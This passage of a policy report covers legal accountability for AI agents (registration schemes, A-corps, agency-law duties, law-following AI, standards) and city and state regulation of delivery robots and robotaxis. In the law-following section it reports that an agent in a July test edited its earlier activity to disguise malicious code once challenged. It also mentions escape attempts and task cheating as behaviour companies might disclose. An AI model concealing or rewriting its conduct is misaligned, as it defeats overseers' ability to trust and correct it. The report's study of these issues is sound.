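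| Deletes a family's photographs | The user or builders, if careless, subject to any contract | The software's manufacturer, if the software was defective |
| Causes harm, but nobody can trace who runs it | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice, unless the victim can identify the product |

### Hadfield's register of agents

Gillian Hadfield wants governments to solve the problem in the last row of the table. She raised it in October 2024 in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, and her 2026 paper sets out a full proposal. A government would require every agent to have a public identity linked to an accountable person or business. Companies already work this way, so someone who wants to sue a company can look up its official address for legal papers instead of tracking down the shareholders.

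Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration. Hadfield compares this to employers' duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The rule would spread enforcement across thousands of businesses, so the government would not have to find every agent itself.

Registration would also give the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Suppose the agent with $100,000 to invest in an online shop rents a warehouse, and the warehouse company checks its registration. Officials later find that the agent is selling heaters it knows to be dangerous, and revoke the registration. The warehouse, suppliers and payment company must then stop dealing with it. The agent may still be running, but it can no longer do much business.

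The private identification schemes run by websites and card networks could also expel this agent. But, as Hadfield argues, they cannot settle claims by outsiders. Suppose one of the heaters burns down the house next door to the buyer's. The neighbour never dealt with the agent and has no contract with the scheme that approved it. A private scheme might name the owner, but it could also refuse, or have no record because the agent belonged to a rival scheme. With a public register, the neighbour could find out who owns the agent and sue them.

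Registration would not settle who should pay. Hadfield leaves legislatures to choose between the user, the developer and, eventually, the agent itself, which would then need its own assets or insurance. She found no American register specifically for any kind of AI, though China registers algorithms and chatbots.

In August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu published a milder version based on a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry and regulatory bodies.

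| | Hadfield's paper | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | A public authority | A third party |
| Who can see the owner's name | Anyone who needs to bring a claim | The registry, which can disclose it when necessary |
| Whether businesses must check | Yes | Generally no |
| Whether it needs a new law | Yes | Not to begin with |

Under the August version, an agent would show each business a pseudonymous identifier, much like a number plate. The business could ignore it, confirm that it was valid, or ask the registry for more information. A profile would list the agent's underlying models, the tests they had undergone, the person or company responsible, and what the agent had permission to do.

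The industry could start this sooner because it doesn't need a legislature. But revoking an agent's registration is less effective if checks are optional. Some sellers won't check because they might lose a sale, and an agent with a revoked registration can go to them. Hadfield and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting stricter requirements for activities such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Compulsory checks make most sense for these activities, since one mistake could do far more damage than a mistake in buying a coat.

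### Cost, privacy and agents that never register

Registering every copy of an agent separately would be expensive, because an agent can divide a job among hundreds of copies that each exist for a fraction of a second. Registering the owner once and letting the copies share an identity would be cheaper, but the register would then have to record which copy had permission to do what.

Some of the burden would fall on people who don't use agents. A shop that must check every agent has to know which visitors are agents, and the easiest way for an agent to avoid the check is to pose as a human. Shops might respond by making everyone prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues accept that this could be a nuisance, and the nuisance is a good reason not to require checks for small purchases.

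A central register that handled every check could also threaten privacy by building a detailed record of where people's agents shopped and what they bought. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, and discusses their implications for privacy and the concentration of power. The August proposal would give an agent a different identifier for each business, so two shops could not easily combine their records. A neutral party could hold the owner's identity and release it only through a legal process. These measures would protect the owner from shops better than from the register, which might still see every request.

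Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download one and run it at home, where no laboratory can cut them off. A warehouse owner can still refuse to rent to an unregistered agent, but an agent can post fake reviews or attack a website without anyone's agreement. A register would do little to stop that, though it might make honest agents easier to recognise.

An agent barred from banks might also turn to cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to refuse such payments unless a human explicitly instructs them otherwise. This could work for an agent a company controls, but the owner of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

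Foreign operators raise similar problems. For AI models, Hadfield argues that foreign developers would register because domestic customers would otherwise face penalties for buying from them. The same reasoning applies to a foreign agent that deals with American suppliers. The state could also require the agent's owner to name someone in the country to receive legal papers. But a supplier that won in court might be unable to collect if the owner's money was abroad.

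### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to deal with both the copies and the money. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The AI in charge would hold a secret digital key and issue limited credentials to its copies and helpers. One copy might be allowed to look at prices but not buy, and another to spend up to $100. A shop would check the credential before accepting an order, without needing to know which copy had placed it. If the credential was valid, the A-corp could not later claim that one of its helpers had exceeded its authority.

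An owner would normally risk only the money invested in the A-corp. If an owner invested $5,000 and the A-corp caused $60,000 of damage, the victim might recover only the $5,000. Courts could make the owner pay more if the A-corp never had enough money for its business or if the owner had ordered the wrongdoing, but the victim would first have to convince the court. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would protect victims more reliably. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes registration, with limited liability as an incentive, and would let courts hold owners personally liable in cases of abuse.

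*How to Count AIs* prefers limited liability partly because it would attract owners to a voluntary system. That is an advantage, since an owner with unlimited liability might prefer an agent nobody could trace. But limited liability also makes the A-corp useful to someone who wants to take large risks at other people's expense.

President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a law on such companies, which was before the Argentine Congress in August 2026. Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires giving agents legal personhood, because existing law can hold people and companies responsible for them.

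### Loyalty to the user and obedience to the law

Registration identifies the person behind an AI agent but doesn't specify how the agent should treat that person. Agency law has such rules for human agents. Kolt explains that a human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent must also be loyal, which rules out taking a secret commission, for example. Human agents can usually appoint someone else to help only if they reasonably believe the principal would agree, or in an emergency.

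A travel agent with these duties would not be allowed to pick a worse flight in return for payment from the airline. The same rule would stop an AI agent from favouring sellers who pay its maker. Kolt notes that profit-making companies build the leading agents, so users need some such protection even if the software has no interests of its own.

The law's usual ways of enforcing these duties work less well on AI agents. A commission or a fine can influence a human agent, but Kolt quotes two legal scholars who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Many failures come from incompetence, which a fine doesn't fix. An agent is hard to monitor when it works faster than people can follow, and a second AI system watching the first may have the same faults. Shutting an agent down may be costly if a business depends on it.

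*How to Count AIs* disagrees about money, arguing that any agent with a goal needs resources to pursue it, so the threat of losing them should influence what it does. That could work for an agent that runs a shop for years, but it is less convincing for one that exists for ten minutes to buy concert tickets, because it has no use for the money once it has finished. In that case a penalty has to influence the person or company behind the agent.

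*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes preventing illegal acts by AI agents. The law would place duties directly on agents and require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. The proposal would start with high-stakes uses such as government, and with basic laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think such translation is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws as people wrote them. They see their proposal as an addition to liability for users and developers. The proposal matters most for governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. Some staff may refuse an official's order to spy on political opponents, but an agent designed only for loyalty might obey.

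If a company told a law-following agent to get a rival's customer list, the agent would refuse to break into the rival's computers. If an agent did break in, agency law might help a court decide whether the company was responsible, and registration would help the rival find the company. The proposals would work better together because each addresses a failure the others don't.

Knowing the law may not be enough to make an agent follow it. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the July test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This suggests it could recognise how its conduct would look to others, although AISI could not be certain when it understood that its actions were real. Developers would therefore have to test an agent's behaviour as well as its knowledge of the law.

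The law can also be unclear, as when two courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping assistant. An agent told to obey the law could not have known which court would prevail. If it refused in every doubtful case, a large company could keep rival agents away just by sending a threatening letter. This is a reason for starting with clear and serious crimes, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest.

### Public standards

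Governments are also working on technical standards, which don't need a new statute. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes training agents to behave well as useful but not enough, because other people also need ways to identify agents and deal with them.

In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 its AI centre asked the public how to secure agents against attacks. In February the centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and another part of NIST published a paper on how existing methods for identifying users and granting permissions might apply to agents.

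Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, make particular people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, as NIST's standards normally are. In August, Hadfield and colleagues judged that work on agent standards was still at an early stage.

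Hadfield and colleagues also want AI companies to publish regular "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how their models behave in use. The figures could cover attempts to escape, cheating on tasks and misuse by customers. Most of the companies already have much of this information. Hadfield and colleagues hope that if one company published, the others would feel pressure to do the same, but a company with bad figures would have good reason to wait until the law required it.

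A voluntary standard can still affect a court case. If most hotels limited what their AI purchasing agents could order, a hotel that set no limits would find it harder to persuade a judge that it had taken reasonable care.

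## Cities, robotaxis and delivery robots, to 2026

New York's police could issue a traffic code in 1903 because the city controlled its streets. A city has much less control over an AI agent that buys a coat or reserves a restaurant table. The agent may run in a data centre in one state for a user in another, and police can't stop it as they would a car. The city can set terms only where the agent, or the company behind it, needs something that the city owns, buys, licenses or controls.

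### What a city can demand of software

Cities run websites where residents reserve tennis courts and apply for permits, and they can set conditions for using them, as other site owners do. In 2024 golfers in Los Angeles complained that brokers were booking tee times on the city's site and reselling them. The city then began charging a non-refundable deposit of $10 a player. A broker who can't sell 40 places now loses $400 whether a person or a program booked them, so the city doesn't have to tell the two apart. However, an honest golfer who falls ill also loses $10.

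Cities also buy software. When San José staff asked companies about privacy and data use, the companies were reluctant to answer. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to act together. By March 2024 the GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. That month the coalition published standard contract clauses and a disclosure form for any public agency to use.

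Sellers use the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, to state what each function is for, which settings the customer can change and what data went into training. The coalition keeps the answers in a registry and may publish them. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* contains a similar form and standard terms for AI systems, so the idea has spread beyond California.

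The Federation of American Scientists points out that some of these contracts last more than a decade, so a city may be bound by weak terms for a long time. The federation wants states to require a completed fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. But sellers describe their own products on the form, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found little existing evidence about how agencies use such documents. A contract clause is stronger because the city can withhold payment, but it applies only to what the city buys. A city that buys an agent to schedule building inspections can demand a log of every appointment, but it has no contract covering the agent that a builder uses to request an appointment.

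Local licensing law can reach private dealings. New York City requires people who let their homes for short stays to register, and since September 2023 it has enforced a rule that bars booking platforms such as Airbnb from taking payments for unregistered hosts. The platform must check the registration first, much as Hadfield wants businesses to check an agent's. New York could enforce this because the homes are in the city, whereas an agent that posts fake reviews has no premises there for an inspector to visit.

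### Delivery robots

Cities control kerbs and pavements, so they have more power over machines that need them. Small delivery robots can't work without the pavement, and cities have treated them in very different ways.

| City | Rule for delivery robots |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, from 2017 | At most three per company and nine in the whole city |
| Los Angeles | Limits on speed and weight, accessible signs, data-sharing |
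| Chicago | A trial in 14 neighbourhoods |
| Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson | Banned from pavements and cycle lanes |

*Make Room for Robots*, by Moe and Andrews, reports that more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot trial by mid-April 2026. More than 1,000 of them, over a quarter, also filed incident reports, which included collisions, injuries, and robots blocking wheelchairs and pushchairs. These reports came from people who already wanted the trial paused, and without a count of deliveries they don't show how risky a delivery is. In February an alderman said he would block any expansion in his neighbourhood, citing residents' overwhelming response.

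On 31 August several delivery robots operated by Coco clogged a Chicago pavement. The company blamed a deployment error that made them change route at the same moment as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

No American law settles how a delivery robot should give way to a pedestrian. One Chicago pedestrian recalled that "we instinctively got out of its way", and if enough people do that, robots will have priority in practice before any city council votes on it. Under draft international standards, robots would stand aside and keep a set distance from people. The standards have no legal force in the United States, but a city could make them a condition of its permits.

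Some cities are also considering how delivery robots could help pay for better pavements, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). The money could fund repairs to the surfaces that wheelchair users depend on, and it would also give cities a reason to approve more robots.

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates flight, so cities have little say over delivery drones passing overhead. They can still keep some control through their power over land. Princeton, Texas, used that power to set opening hours for the sites where drones take off.

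### San Francisco and the state of California

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, use city streets under rules that cities mostly don't write. In California, two state agencies make the main decisions. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. A company needs no permit from the city to run robotaxis in San Francisco.

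San Francisco officials tried in 2023 to delay the expansion of robotaxis until the companies could keep the cars out of the way of emergency crews. They obtained a two-month delay, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorised commercial services by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, asked for a rehearing, objecting that Waymo's permit set no limit on area, hours or fleet size and did not require the company to report when its cars obstructed the street. Waymo's authorisation survived the legal challenge, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling.

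The city got better evidence from a blackout on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars correctly treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but many sent requests for the company's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and cars stopped in the road.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually moved off by itself, but as many as 64 cases required someone to retrieve the car. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

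SFMTA admitted that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also could not see where each car had stopped or for how long. Waymo had given the CPUC those details but claimed they were confidential.

### Giving a ticket to a company

Before the DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, police who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had no driver to cite. Since 1 July, they have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which moves responsibility from a "nonexistent" driver to the company, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

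If a robotaxi makes an illegal U-turn in front of an officer, the officer sends a notice and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports. A software correction can stop the whole fleet from repeating the turn, while a fine might teach one human driver not to.

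The rules also respond to the city's complaints about emergencies. Companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also electronically mark an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. During the blackout, the city warned companies to avoid the area around a fire. Twenty-one minutes after the first warning, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo blocking a nearby street.

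| Decision about a California robotaxi | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which federal safety standards its design must meet | Federal government |
| Whether it may drive itself on public roads | DMV |
| Whether it may carry passengers | CPUC |
| What happens after a traffic violation | DMV, after a notice from the police |
| When it must leave the area around a fire | Local emergency officials, under the DMV's rules |

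To get a permit, a company must submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles are safe, and show that it can pay damages. Covington expects disputes over the DMV's authority. The rules require a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the car is driving itself, but federal law may bar states from setting such design requirements.

On November 11 that year, the DMV used its powers to ban Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on Highway 101 on November 5, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic the next day. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones, including incidents in May, and said the ban would last until Waymo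 showed that it had corrected the problem. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 incidents. It also restricted its freeway service in other states and planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Cities have also gained some power to penalise robotaxi companies. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a San Francisco supervisor had called for fines on robotaxis that impede emergency crews. A new California law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 if a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). An earlier version was stricter, according to a California Legislature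 analysis, and required a robotaxi to clear certain obstructions within five minutes if it could still drive.

### Cities in other states

Some states go further than California and expressly forbid local rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so a city whose ambulances encountered stalled robotaxis had to wait for the state to act. In 2026 the state began requiring licences and emergency plans after robotaxis had blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

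San Diego's council called for more safeguards for robotaxis in September 2026 (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In its resolution, the council asked for local control over the vehicles, but a council can't give itself powers that the state has kept.

Minneapolis came closer to writing its own rule. Its council passed an ordinance requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. The council failed to override the veto in October, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The ordinance would have been nearly a ban, because a robotaxi company saves little if it must pay someone to sit in each car.

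### When the maker is also the driver

For most of motoring history, one company built the car, someone else owned it, and the police fined whoever was driving. Waymo both writes the driving software and runs the taxi service. Zoox, which Amazon owns, also designs the vehicle. One company can likewise build and run an AI agent, as OpenAI did with Operator.

This makes the responsible company easier to find, but it also lets many machines fail together. If 829 human drivers met a dark traffic light, some would hesitate and others would go, and they wouldn't all call the same office for advice. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure". He and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want to require companies to get further permits as their fleets grow. Insurers also worry that AI agents sharing a model could fail together.

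The comparison has limits. A passenger chooses where a robotaxi goes but can't order it to run a red light, while an agent's user may give it a harmful instruction. A robotaxi also has a number plate and needs a state permit, but people can run an open-weight model at home without either.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives, even when someone is in the driver's seat. The government authorises a self-driving feature only if it meets a safety test. While the feature is on, the person in the seat commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but must still insure the car and take over if it gives enough warning. The regulator can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Where nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

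The protection applies only to authorised features, so someone who lets any other car steer itself is still legally the driver. Under a similar law for agents, if an authorised agent bought a $350 coat despite a $200 limit, its provider would be responsible. If the agent was unauthorised, the user would have to pay.

The British Act also gives local bodies more power over robotaxis than San Francisco has. A taxi-like service needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

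### Consent and the patchwork

The case for local rules starts with how the machines affect other people on the street. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology around 2018, borrows the sociologist Brian Wynne's description of technology as a large-scale, real-time experiment. A cyclist beside a self-driving car is part of that experiment without having chosen to be, unlike the car's buyer. The essay argues that fewer deaths on average would not settle the matter, because the benefits and risks fall on different people. The public may also have to pay for the roads that the cars need. When a prototype Volvo lost its way in Los Angeles in 2015, a Volvo executive told the mayor, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!"

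Opponents of local rules worry that they will delay driverless cars and conflict from city to city. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that its driverless cars, in 56.7 million miles, had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. If that advantage lasts, some people will die because the cars were kept out. A drive from San Francisco to San José passes through more than a dozen cities, and if one of them required a person in the car, Waymo would have to put someone aboard or route around that city.

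Giving the state full regulatory authority would not guarantee fast permitting. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion article that favours lighter regulation, criticises the state's own permitting as slow and bureaucratic. Waymo's crash figures don't resolve the city's complaint about emergencies, since a fleet could injure fewer people and still block an ambulance.

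The patchwork argument is strongest for rules about how a car drives or who must be in it, because those have to work across a whole journey. It is much weaker for closing a street around a fire. Every California city can use the same kind of electronic message and change only the location, just as cities use the same stop sign but choose which corners to put it on. Cities have even more room to set their own rules for delivery robots, because the robots make short trips and a company can load a different speed limit for each city.

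Sharing data would not create a patchwork of local rules either. California could require every company to report the time, place and length of each stoppage in one format, and share the reports with cities. San Francisco could then check, before the next blackout, whether robotaxis regularly stall outside a fire station.
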